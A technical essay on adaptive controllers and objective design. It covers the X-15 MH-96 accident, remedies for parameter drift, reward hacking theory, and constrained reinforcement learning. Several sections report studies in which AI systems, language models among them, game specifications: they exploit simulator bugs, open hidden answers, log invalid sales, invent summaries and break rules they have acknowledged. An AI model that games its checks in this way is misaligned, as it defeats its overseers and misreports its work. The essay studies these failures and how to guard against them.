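Oscillation was an imperfect sign that the gain was near the edge of stability, and relying on it could leave the gain too low or too high. Over 65 flights, NASA found that electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's commands could look like oscillation and lower the gain when the aircraft needed it high. Play in the mechanical linkage hid small oscillations, so during re-entry the gain could stay at its maximum while the thickening air made the control surfaces more powerful. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics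 and masked the signal that the gain computer relied on. The gain rose past its critical value, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. A governor that raised its gain until the engine began to hunt would have the same weakness, since a worn valve linkage would hide the first small swings.

Most of these errors had no noticeable effect, and pilots preferred the MH-96 to the fixed-gain system for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

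An electrical disturbance began about a minute after launch. The aircraft's heading then drifted, and it was 15 degrees off course at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It entered a spin at Mach 5, recovered at 118,000 feet and went into an inverted dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and the gain did not come down as the air thickened. The oscillation drove the control surfaces to their limits and back at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put its start 17 seconds before the break-up.

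Dydek and colleagues tried to reproduce these events with a simulated aircraft and their model of the MH-96. They had no recorded flight data, so they took the sequence of events from the radio transcript. Eighty seconds into the simulation, they removed 80 per cent of the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated heading drifted to around 15 degrees, the aircraft left its planned path near the peak and spun, and the controller went into a limit cycle. But the simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre, unlike the real one, was not excessive, and the simulated aircraft did not recover from the spin. Dydek and colleagues attribute the real aircraft's recovery to piloting techniques that their model lacked.

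The simulation shows that such a loss of effectiveness could have produced most of the accident, but it is not evidence that the loss happened, and NASA's accounts give more weight to other causes. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board blamed the heading error on distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. The board also concluded that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up.

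Later investigators were more critical of the equipment and of the people on the ground. Barshi and colleagues trace the electrical disturbance to arcing in the motor of an experimental probe, which managers had allowed on board without environmental testing. The disturbance left Adams without reliable control. His main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the usual one. Ground controllers told him he was in good shape although they had clear signs of malfunction. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise points to failures in electrical power, flight control and instrumentation, which contradicts the board's belief that the cockpit instruments had worked properly.

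Lecture slides by the control theorist Hovakimyan attribute the crash only to a "non-robust adaptive controller", which the evidence supports for the final seconds. Before then, there was an electrical fault, a confusing display and missed chances to abort, any of which could have endangered an aircraft with fixed gains. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96, as he was supposed to do when he switched to manual control. An operator who takes over from an adaptive controller under stress may forget to turn it off, so switching to manual control should turn it off automatically.

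### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct cure for drift is to make the parameter leak away slowly. In the example, the rule becomes

dk/dt = 10y² − 0.00125k

Engineers call this sigma-modification, after the usual symbol for the leak rate. The rise and the leak balance when k(k − 1)² = 80, which gives k = 5, far below the unstable value of 16.2. The reading then settles at −0.025, somewhat worse than after an hour of drift.

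The leak also lowers good settings. If a technician corrects the sensor, the error vanishes but the leak continues. After about 21 minutes k falls below 1, and the machine runs away until the error is large enough to push k up again. At the same leak rate, about nine minutes of quiet running would take a governor's gain from 20 to 10, which is too low for a full loss of load. If designers have a trusted value for the gain, they can make it leak towards that value instead of zero. Leakage also doesn't protect against every disturbance. In the example, an offset above about 0.68 would still carry k past 16.2.

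A dead zone turns the tuning off while the error is small. With a threshold of 0.02, k stops rising at 6 after seven minutes, and the designers accept any remaining error below the threshold. They must also know how large the disturbances can be. An offset of 0.4 would keep the reading outside the dead zone until k reached 21, but the loop would become unstable before then, after about 12 minutes.

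Dead zones are weaker still when the machine itself changes. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, explains that while signals vary too little to be informative, a machine's properties can change without causing any error. The tuned parameters stay fixed and gradually become wrong. When the signals vary more, a burst of large error follows, and Tsakalis proves that a dead zone cannot rule this out however slowly the machine changes. For example, if an engine runs at constant load for a month while its valve wears, the gain can become outdated, and the first sudden change of load may cause a burst of error.

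Normalisation divides the adjustment by a measure of signal size, for instance replacing 10y² with 10y²/(1 + y²). This prevents violent adjustments when signals are large, but slows tuning when the error is greatest. It does almost nothing to prevent slow drift. In the example, the readings are so small that the divisor stays close to 1, and k still reaches 16.2 after about 3.25 hours.

Projection keeps the parameters inside a range the designers fix beforehand. If the range for k is 2 to 10, the gain reaches 10 after about 40 minutes and stays there. Unlike the other three remedies, projection bounds the gain however large the disturbance is. But it is difficult to find a range that contains a good setting for every condition and no unstable settings.

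The engine's governor needs a gain of at least 20 to handle a full loss of load. The upper limit depends on the steam valve. If the valve behaves like two lags of 0.02 seconds each, Routh's test puts the limit of stability at a gain of 300. A permitted range of 30 to 100 therefore leaves a margin at both ends. Wear that slows the valve lowers the stability limit. With two lags of 0.1 seconds each, the limit would fall to 60, inside the permitted range, so the range needs rechecking whenever maintenance finds that the valve has slowed.

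Projection does not prevent bursts inside the range. Tsakalis shows that, with unfavourable signals, even a tiny disturbance can move the estimated parameters to the edge of their range, and a later change in the signals then causes a burst of error. The worst error grows with the width of the range and does not disappear as the disturbance shrinks, which is a reason to keep the range as narrow as the engine's duties allow. Fixed bounds are the best starting point, with a dead zone inside them so that the gain does not stay at one end.

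The evidence on filtering is mixed. Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the output error only moved the dangerous frequency lower. Kokotovic and colleagues describe a filter that improves stability if the designers know at which frequencies the real part of H is negative. This filter enters the stability sum only through its squared magnitude, so it reduces the harmful terms without adding phase shift, which probably explains why the findings differ. However, designers often lack the knowledge of the fast dynamics that this filter requires.

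### What a stability proof now covers

The harsh 1983 verdict applied to algorithms without these protections. In 1997, Tsakalis reported that modified algorithms kept all signals bounded without requiring designers to inject test signals. The established theorems still assume that disturbances are bounded, that neglected dynamics are small enough, and usually that designers know which way the actuator pushes and roughly where the good settings lie.

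The replacement that Dydek and colleagues designed for the MH-96 shows what such conditions look like in practice. Once the size of the parameter vector θ exceeds a chosen maximum θ_max, the tuning law adds the term

−θ(1 − |θ|/θ_max)²

which pulls the parameters back. Inside the bound the term is absent, so good settings do not leak away. The law also subtracts the part of the error that comes from actuators at their limits, because no amount of tuning can remove it. In simulation, this controller completed the flight with the same 80 per cent loss of effectiveness that had defeated the model of the MH-96.

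One simulated failure on one planned trajectory cannot support Dydek and colleagues' claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the new tuning law, because the replacement controller measured more of the aircraft's motion and was built on a well-designed fixed controller. The proof for the new controller requires that the actuator limits are known and that the control surface still pushes in the expected direction. The underlying theorem, from Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, guarantees bounded behaviour only when commands vary slowly enough.

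Anyone approving a self-tuning governor in 2026 should ask for the same list of conditions and compare it with the worst disturbances the engine may face. A sudden loss of load is a large, fast disturbance, and a theorem about slow changes may not cover it. Tsakalis notes that the guarantees typically concern the average error over time, which can stay small while brief peaks are large. A one-second overspeed would barely change an hour's average. Even a governor with a sound proof and a narrow gain range therefore needs something that acts on the speed itself, such as a safety filter or the independent trip.

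## Writing the objective and searching it for loopholes

A controller whose settings never drift can still wreck the engine if its objective leaves out something important. The engine's value formula needs only a line of calculus to show it. The slope of

V(n) = 100n − 20n³

is 100 − 60n², which reaches zero at n = √(5/3), or about 1.29. Below that speed, running faster always raises the value, and nothing in the formula makes the rise stop at 1.05.

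| Speed | Value V | Rotor stress as a share of its rated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75.4 | 81% |
| 1.00 | 80.0 | 100% |
| 1.05 (operating limit) | 81.8 | 110% |
| 1.10 (shutdown speed) | 83.4 | 121% |
| 1.20 | 85.4 | 144% |
| 1.29 (peak) | 86.1 | 167% |
| 1.40 | 85.1 | 196% |

At the peak, the stress in the rotor is 67 per cent above its rated value, and the engine is turning faster than the 125 per cent that Weaver gives as the usual emergency ceiling. The peak is worth only 5 per cent more to the owner than running at the operating limit, but an optimiser still chooses it because V has no penalty for stress.

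The value of n at which V peaks depends on the running cost, as the earlier example of a halved fuel price showed, and not on the rotor's strength. If the cost were 30.3n³ or more, V would peak at a value of n below 1.05 and the same omission would do no harm.

### How a slow optimiser hides the fault

Suppose an extremum seeker starts at 0.90 and raises its target speed every hour by 0.0001 times the slope of V. The first step is about 0.005. After a 24-hour acceptance test, the engine is running at 1.01, and the controller appears to the inspectors to have found rated speed and nearly settled there. The engine passes 1.05 at about hour 35 and reaches the shutdown speed at about hour 52. A seeker with steps ten times larger would have tripped the engine within six hours, during the test.

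Other weak optimisers look safe for longer. A controller that can choose only speeds of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 will always choose 1.00. If someone then replaces it with a version that can choose any speed, the engine accelerates towards 1.29 until the trip stops it.

The software update made the controller better at raising V but did not change V itself, since the stored copy matches the one in use. To the operators, the aim seems to have changed because the engine held rated speed for a year and began to overspeed after the update. Engineers can check the explanation by running the old and new optimisers on the same V in simulation, with the same choice of speeds and plenty of time. If both end up near 1.29, the fault was in the objective before the update, and going back to the old optimiser would only hide it again.

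### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

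J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, some switch from one policy to another improves the proxy but makes the true result worse. For the engine, π could be running at 1.10 and π′ at 1.05. V is 1.5 units higher at 1.10, but the owner would much prefer 1.05.

A reward that leaves something out is not always hackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the householder. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in the choice of rooms raises the proxy while lowering the true total. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small differences in value can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen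 is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

Their main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the controller can vary its action probabilities slightly in any direction. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This remains true when the controller is restricted to near-optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

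The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy earns it. A proxy that ranks every pure choice correctly can therefore still rank mixtures wrongly. Suppose V ignores wear, which lowers the engine's true value to 78 at a speed of 1.00 and 78.5 at 1.05, and leaves it at 75.4 at 0.90. V still ranks these three speeds correctly. But it gives a policy that spends 80 per cent of its time at 1.05 and the rest at 0.90 a higher value than a steady 1.00 (80.6 against 80), when the policy's true value is slightly lower (77.9 against 78).

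With a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists that is not just a copy of the true ranking, as long as the policies differ in what they do. If the controller can only hold one of those three speeds, one such proxy would score 1.00 and 1.05 equally and 0.90 lower. V is also unhackable there, because it ranks the three speeds exactly as the true value does. Limiting what a controller can choose therefore protects against hacking, and Skalse and colleagues recommend either that or limiting how hard it optimises.

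The theorem doesn't predict damage; in the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition ignores the size of the loss, so the mixture above, which loses the owner about a tenth of a unit, counts just as much as a burst rotor. It also counts harmless pairs, such as an excellent policy with a poor proxy score that no optimiser would find. The proofs cover only problems with finitely many states and actions. For someone approving a controller, this means that a flexible policy will almost never have a perfect proxy, and that only a search can show how much loss the imperfections cause.

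### Abrupt failures as optimisers improve

The same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published the first systematic experiments on the effect of a stronger optimiser in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and measured the true reward separately. In their main test, they enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

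| Task | Proxies tried | True reward fell | The fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The clearest abrupt fall in true reward came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks drove the car they controlled down the slip road and merged, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept the car stopped on the slip road. The cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the average journey time became much longer, because the stopped car never arrived. A plot of true reward against network size for the smaller networks would have shown no sign of the coming fall.

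Training time, precision of control and quality of observations also mattered, along with network size. With one Riverraid proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training raised it at first and then lowered it. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in a traffic task, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the Covid task. An engine controller could cross a similar threshold when it gets a faster valve or a better speed sensor, even if its software stays the same.

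Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases, and agents hacked the proxy anyway. The same could happen with the engine. V and the owner's real return may rise together in every record at speeds up to 1.05, so V would look like an excellent proxy after a year of safe operation. But we can't tell from those records what happens at speeds the engine has never reached.

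The experimenters made the proxies faulty on purpose, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives fail. Whether the insulin task belongs among the five also depends on whose aims count as true. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, and the reward that fell measured the cost to a patient who could not easily afford the extra insulin. The abruptness of the failures is the more useful finding, because it means that good behaviour from today's optimiser is weak evidence that the next one will behave well.

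### Faulty scores and faulty environments

A controller can exploit a mistake in the formula that scores it or in the environment where it earns the score. The two kinds of mistake need different repairs, so it helps to know which one the controller is exploiting. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms, distinguishes misspecified scores from previously unknown bugs in software or hardware. It also notes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

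Several examples of faulty scores come from small machines. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list compiled by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, includes a Roomba vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. A Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the curve. A simulated bicycle was rewarded for approaching a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles around the goal.

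The case closest to the engine involves a tokamak, a machine that holds very hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learner whose objective was to keep the plasma stable in the tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. It succeeded partly by using coils that the designers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists had always known to avoid this strain, so nobody had written down a rule against it. They feared that the controller would eventually break something and asked the researchers not to use it again. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

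In other cases the score was reasonable but the simulation was flawed. Krakovna's list describes a 1998 program that evolved ways to land an aircraft in simulation. It evolved a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which produced a perfect score for what would have been a crash. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent learned movements that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing. Dharna and colleagues explain that such a policy fails in the real game because it depends on states where the imitation is wrong. A torque policy trained in a crude simulation of the rotor may likewise depend on the simulation's errors.

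This problem also occurs in physical machines. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit as an oscillator. The best circuit scored almost perfectly but did not oscillate steadily. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Both kinds of mistake contributed, since the laboratory was full of stray signals and the score checked stability over only two milliseconds.

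Collections like these show what can go wrong but not how often it does, because people submit striking cases and not objectives that worked. To measure frequency, researchers have to build the same loophole into many tests and count how often systems exploit it.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Two studies from May 2026 did this with large language models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, whose work is also discussed earlier, built eight tasks in which an unintended action scores well. In one, a model logs sales on the last day of a quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the checking program accepts any answer in the right format. Every leading model they tested took the unintended action at least some of the time in most of the tasks. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two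 Claude models did so least often.

They also varied how much the models reasoned. All six models in this test gamed more often with high reasoning effort than with low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less in at least one task when it reasoned more. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. More reasoning therefore has a weaker influence on gaming than reinforcement learning does. The researchers could not tell whether reinforcement learning had taught the models particular tricks or a general style of reasoning that finds them.

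Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted the loopholes themselves. They gave models text-based games to play, together with a simulated set of computer files. Some files held the answer to the game or the opponent's private instructions, and others showed that the game's program had a bug. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, the bug let a player put a large disc on a smaller one. Because the researchers had placed each loophole, a program could detect its use without a person or another model to judge.

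Across 12 models and 21 games, the models used a planted loophole in 17.2 per cent of runs, each consisting of three games in a row. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 per cent. The rate also depended heavily on the type of loophole, averaging 34.8 per cent for bugs in the game, 12.7 per cent for hidden answers and 3.8 per cent for rewriting the opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited bugs in 28 per cent of runs, so a model that avoids one kind of loophole may still exploit another.

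In further experiments on five of the models, harder puzzles generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. Three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. They often took several games to find the hidden answer, and after using it once they nearly always used it again.

Some of these actions may have been innocent. The main test told models to follow the rules of the game but did not mention the files, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open one out of curiosity. Curiosity is a weaker explanation for the repetition, and for the written reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them. Both studies used only tasks designed to tempt models to break the rules, so their percentages do not measure how often models do so in ordinary use. Newer models have also replaced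 many of those tested.

These figures have little bearing on a small network that reads speed and load. They matter if a language model writes the engine's control code or tunes it against a simulator, since the model could exploit a bug in the simulator or a loose acceptance test. The results on task difficulty suggest that engineers should not demand a fuel saving that the engine cannot deliver, and should give the model a way to report failure. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any summary they could not do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7 per cent. A similar option worked less well in their programming tasks.

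### Searching the engine's objective

A loophole search is meant to find the bad optimum before the controller does, in a setting where reaching it does no harm. It starts on paper, with a list of what the score omits. For V, the list would include rotor stress, fatigue, vibration, bearing temperature and the safety of anyone nearby. Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three types, which are useful prompts for the search. The weights may be wrong, as when 20n³ understates the true running cost. The score may measure the wrong thing, such as valve position instead of torque. Or it may cover too little, as V does because it counts an hour's money but not the rotor's remaining life.

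Reviewers also need to list the actions the controller can take. The tokamak team could have asked in advance what each coil was for and what would happen if the controller used it constantly. For the engine, reviewers would ask the same questions about the steam valve, any bypass valve, the cooling and the lubrication, and remove every command the controller does not need.

Next, the engineers optimise the score as hard as they can in simulation. The simulated engine must be free to overspeed, so they switch off its trip and remove any cap on its speed. A simulator that stops at 1.10 would miss the peak at 1.29. For V alone, a computer can quickly try every speed from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01. For a learned policy, they should train larger networks than they plan to use in service, and train them for longer, with finer torque commands and cleaner sensors, and from many starting points.

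They should also use more than one kind of search. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon of the game NetHack. The agent learned to stay on the first level and eat a mould that causes hallucinations, until a nearby monster happened to take on the Oracle's appearance and the program recorded a success. This gave it an unprecedented recorded success rate of 40 per cent. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same game without finding this loophole.

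Engineers can test the search with planted loopholes like those Roth and colleagues used. Suppose the engineers alter the simulated fuel meter so that it reads zero above a speed of 1.35. The cost term then disappears, and the measured value jumps from about 86 to 135. An extremum seeker with a small wobble will climb to 1.29 and stop, because the value dips slightly before the jump. A search across the whole range will find the fault immediately. If a search misses a planted loophole, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

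The engineers then compare the score with outcomes they measure separately. For the engine, they would plot rotor stress, bearing temperature and estimated maintenance cost beside V for optimisers of increasing strength, and look for the point where V keeps improving but another measure gets worse. They also need to check that the simulated behaviour is physically possible. If the simulated engine delivers more work than its steam supplies, the optimiser has found a bug in the simulator.

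These outside measures have to stay out of the score during the search, or the optimiser will learn to satisfy them too. People watching a video are not a safe substitute. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues also describe, people judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

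After the comparison, the engineers revise the formula, the available actions or the simulator. Each revision can open a new loophole, so it needs a new search. Suppose the simulator reads the speed once a minute, and the engineers decide that any minute with a reading above 1.05 will earn nothing. At 60 per cent load, the engine can slow from 1.29 to 1.05 in 1.2 seconds with the drive cut, and return in 1.8 seconds at full drive. A policy that can predict the readings could therefore run the engine at 1.29 for about 57 seconds of every minute and still earn full value. Checking the highest speed in each minute would close this loophole.

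Engineers can stop searching when a search much stronger than the controller they intend to install finds no loophole that matters. That result holds only for the setup they tested, so a new optimiser, valve, sensor or fuel price is a reason to repeat the search. Dharna and colleagues advise treating an objective as untrusted even after extensive testing.

### Whether better specification is enough

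Many engineers would say that these are ordinary bugs, where somebody wrote the wrong formula, somebody else noticed, and they corrected it. There is good evidence for this view. The tokamak controller worked well once the researchers had removed the coils, and nearly every case in the collections ends with a simple fix. Four of the nine deliberately faulty proxies that Pan and colleagues wrote did no harm as networks grew. Even Skalse and colleagues, despite their discouraging theorem, observed in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice if people took some care.

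There is also evidence that fixing one loophole may not be enough. In 2019, a team at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to carry a wall away across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised agents for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by exploiting how the simulator handled forces, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls. The NetHack loophole shows that a game can seem sound until a better optimiser plays it. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a specific exploit, gaming fell but did not disappear. They point out that real users would seldom know which exploit to name.

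Both sides agree that people can usually repair a loophole once they know about it. They disagree about where people will find it. In a video game, the first discovery wastes an afternoon. The tokamak loophole was discovered on a real machine, which survived, but an engine may not survive reaching 1.29 for the first time. Better specification is therefore always worth the effort, but it works as a safeguard only if people find each dangerous loophole before the controller reaches it on the real engine.

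How likely that is depends on how much the controller can do. V has a single input, so anyone who plots it will see the fault. The engineers who call this an ordinary bug are right about a controller that only picks a steady speed. A policy that reads a dozen sensors and commands the fuel, valves and cooling several times a second has too many possible behaviours for anyone to plot or search completely. Its owner should expect at least one loophole to remain, and should make sure the engine stays below 1.05 even when a higher speed would score better on the objective.

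## Choosing where the limit goes: in the objective, in the optimisation or outside both

Engineers can write the 1.05 limit into the objective as a penalty, give it to the optimiser as a constraint, or enforce it with a safety filter between the controller and the steam valve. All three can hold the engine at 1.05 during the acceptance test, but they differ when prices change, when the controller is still learning, and when rare events occur.

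### A penalty in the objective

The simplest approach is to subtract a cost for any speed above the limit:

V(n) − λ · max(0, n − 1.05)

The penalty is zero up to the limit and grows by λ for each unit of speed above it. V is still rising at 1.05, with a slope of 100 − 60 × 1.05² = 33.85, so the best speed stays at 1.05 only if λ is at least 33.85. With λ = 30 the best speed is 1.08, and with λ = 20 it is 1.15.

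Suppose the designers choose λ = 40, and the limit holds until the value of output rises from 100 to 150 per unit of speed. Above the limit, the slope of the score is now 150 − 60n² − 40, which reaches zero at n = √(110/60), or about 1.35. The penalty at that speed is 12.2, but the score after subtracting it is still 141.3, compared with 134.3 at the limit. Because λ and the 1.05 limit have not changed, a comparison with the stored copy would find the penalty unchanged. The trip would stop the engine at 1.10, but the controller would drive it back towards the trip after every restart.

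A much larger λ is the obvious answer. With λ = 1,000, the limit would hold until output was worth more than about 1,066 per unit of speed. For a controller that only chooses a steady speed from a known formula, that is a perfectly good solution. (Squaring the excess to make the penalty smoother is not, because a squared penalty has no slope at the limit itself. Even with λ = 1,000, the best speed would be 1.066.)

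Large penalties are less reliable for a controller that learns a whole policy, because a rare, short overspeed adds very little to the total. Suppose a sluggish valve setting saves 0.0001 in running cost every second, but lets the engine run 0.04 over the limit for one second a month, when the load disconnects. The penalty for that second is 1,000 × 0.04 = 40. The saving over 30 days is about 259, so the sluggish setting scores better.

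A learner also has to cross the limit before it receives the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and angle. The reward was at most 1 per time step. With no penalty, the drone broke a limit in 82.8 per cent of training steps. The most effective penalty they tried, 0.1 per violation, reduced this only to 67.0 per cent, and training did not converge with penalties above 1.

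Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a requirement, as raising the limit does, but can pass for routine tuning. On the engine, a log entry recording a change in λ from 40 to 30 looks harmless, although the change moves the best speed from 1.05 to 1.08. People would rightly object if the entry recorded that increase in speed directly.

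They mainly criticise a cruder penalty, which applies at every value of the limited quantity, not just beyond the limit. For the engine this would be V(n) − λn. The best speed is then 1.05 only if λ is exactly 33.85, while λ = 40 gives 1.00 and wastes some of the permitted range. In some problems no coefficient works. Their example is to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level. Any coefficient under 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any coefficient over 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly cautious, because the right answer lies between the two.

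Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences, where no sharp threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable. Fuel use, valve wear and jerky torque on the engine are examples. The owner would accept a little more of one for a little less of another, but nobody wants to trade rotor speed in this way.

### A constraint in the optimisation

A constrained optimiser receives the limit as a separate requirement and looks for the best score that meets it. In reinforcement learning the usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost C and a budget b to the usual states, actions and discounted rewards. In the form that *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) gives, a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning, the aim is to

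maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ b

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce. For the engine, C could be 1 for every second above 1.05 and 0 otherwise.

The weakness comes from the E and the Σ, which apply the budget to an average of totals. Without discounting, a budget might allow 36 seconds of overspeed per hour, or 1 per cent. With full drive and no load, the engine goes from 1.05 to 1.10 in 0.15 seconds, so 36 seconds is ample time to wreck it. A policy could also never overspeed for 999 hours, then overspeed for the whole of the thousandth, and still average 3.6 seconds per hour, a tenth of the budget. This cost also ignores how far the engine overspeeds, because it counts only seconds, so it is the same at 1.06 as at 1.60.

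Setting b to zero closes these gaps on paper, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have no chance of happening. But the usual way of solving the problem still involves violations. It replaces the fixed λ with a Lagrange multiplier, which the optimiser adjusts as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (cost − budget))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violation. It rises while the policy is over budget and can fall when the policy is under it. The step size η determines how quickly the multiplier changes.

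For the engine, let the cost be the speed n and the budget be 1.05. In each round the optimiser picks the speed that maximises V(n) − λ(n − 1.05), which is n = √((100 − λ)/60), and then updates λ.

| Round | Speed with η = 100 | Speed with η = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.291 | 1.291 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 1.068 | 1.291 |
| 4 | 1.054 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 1.051 | 1.291 |

With η = 100 the multiplier converges to 33.85 without an engineer having to calculate it. But every speed along the way is above the limit, because only a violation can raise λ. If the value of output later rises to 150, the multiplier will settle at 83.85, but in the first round after the rise the best speed is 1.39, even higher than with the fixed penalty of 40.

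With η = 300, the speed swings indefinitely between far too fast and far too slow, much as a badly tuned governor hunts. The cause is also similar. According to the textbook, the update accumulates past error, as integral control does, so it responds late. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in learned policies, which alternate between breaking the constraint and being too conservative. One remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the size and trend of the current violation as well as to the accumulated total. With this change, the policy was strongly unsafe less often in the *Safety-Gymnasium* experiments.

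Those experiments include tasks close to the engine's, in which simulated robots earn reward for running fast under a speed limit. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), the limit is half the speed that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reaches when unconstrained. Each time step over the limit counts as one violation, and 25 are allowed per episode. On the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, unconstrained PPO reached 36.77 times that allowance, or about 919 steps over the limit. PPO with a multiplier ended with 0.00 violations and 44 per cent of the unconstrained reward. Most of the lost reward is due to the limit itself, since a robot held to half speed can hardly earn much more than half the reward.

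Across six robots and eight constrained algorithms, 4 of the 48 averages exceeded the limit, the worst by a factor of 2.38. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar spread on these tasks. Some algorithms earned more reward on two of the robots but had difficulty staying within the limit, while two penalty-based algorithms lost reward because the penalty changed sharply near the limit.

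Constraints have advantages over penalties. Engineers state the limit in its own units, so a reviewer can check it. Meeting the limit also takes less trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried hit the target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for a multiplier. The constrained classifier was 84 per cent accurate, against 74 per cent for the penalised one that came closest to the target. The researchers add that a constraint satisfied on training data may still fail on new data.

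A multiplier is therefore a good tool for training in simulation, where violations do no damage. It also suits limits that are averages. For example, if the rotor's maker allows 200 hours a year above rated speed, a constrained optimiser can decide when best to use them.

### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

Osei (October 2026) applied this approach to specification gaming in a small study, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The simulated room had 25 cells, four of them dirty, and one disposal bin. The robot could vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. Its proxy reward counted cells that did not look dirty, so covering dirt raised this reward as much as removing it. The true reward, which the robot never received, counted dirt delivered to the bin.

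| | Proxy reward only | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
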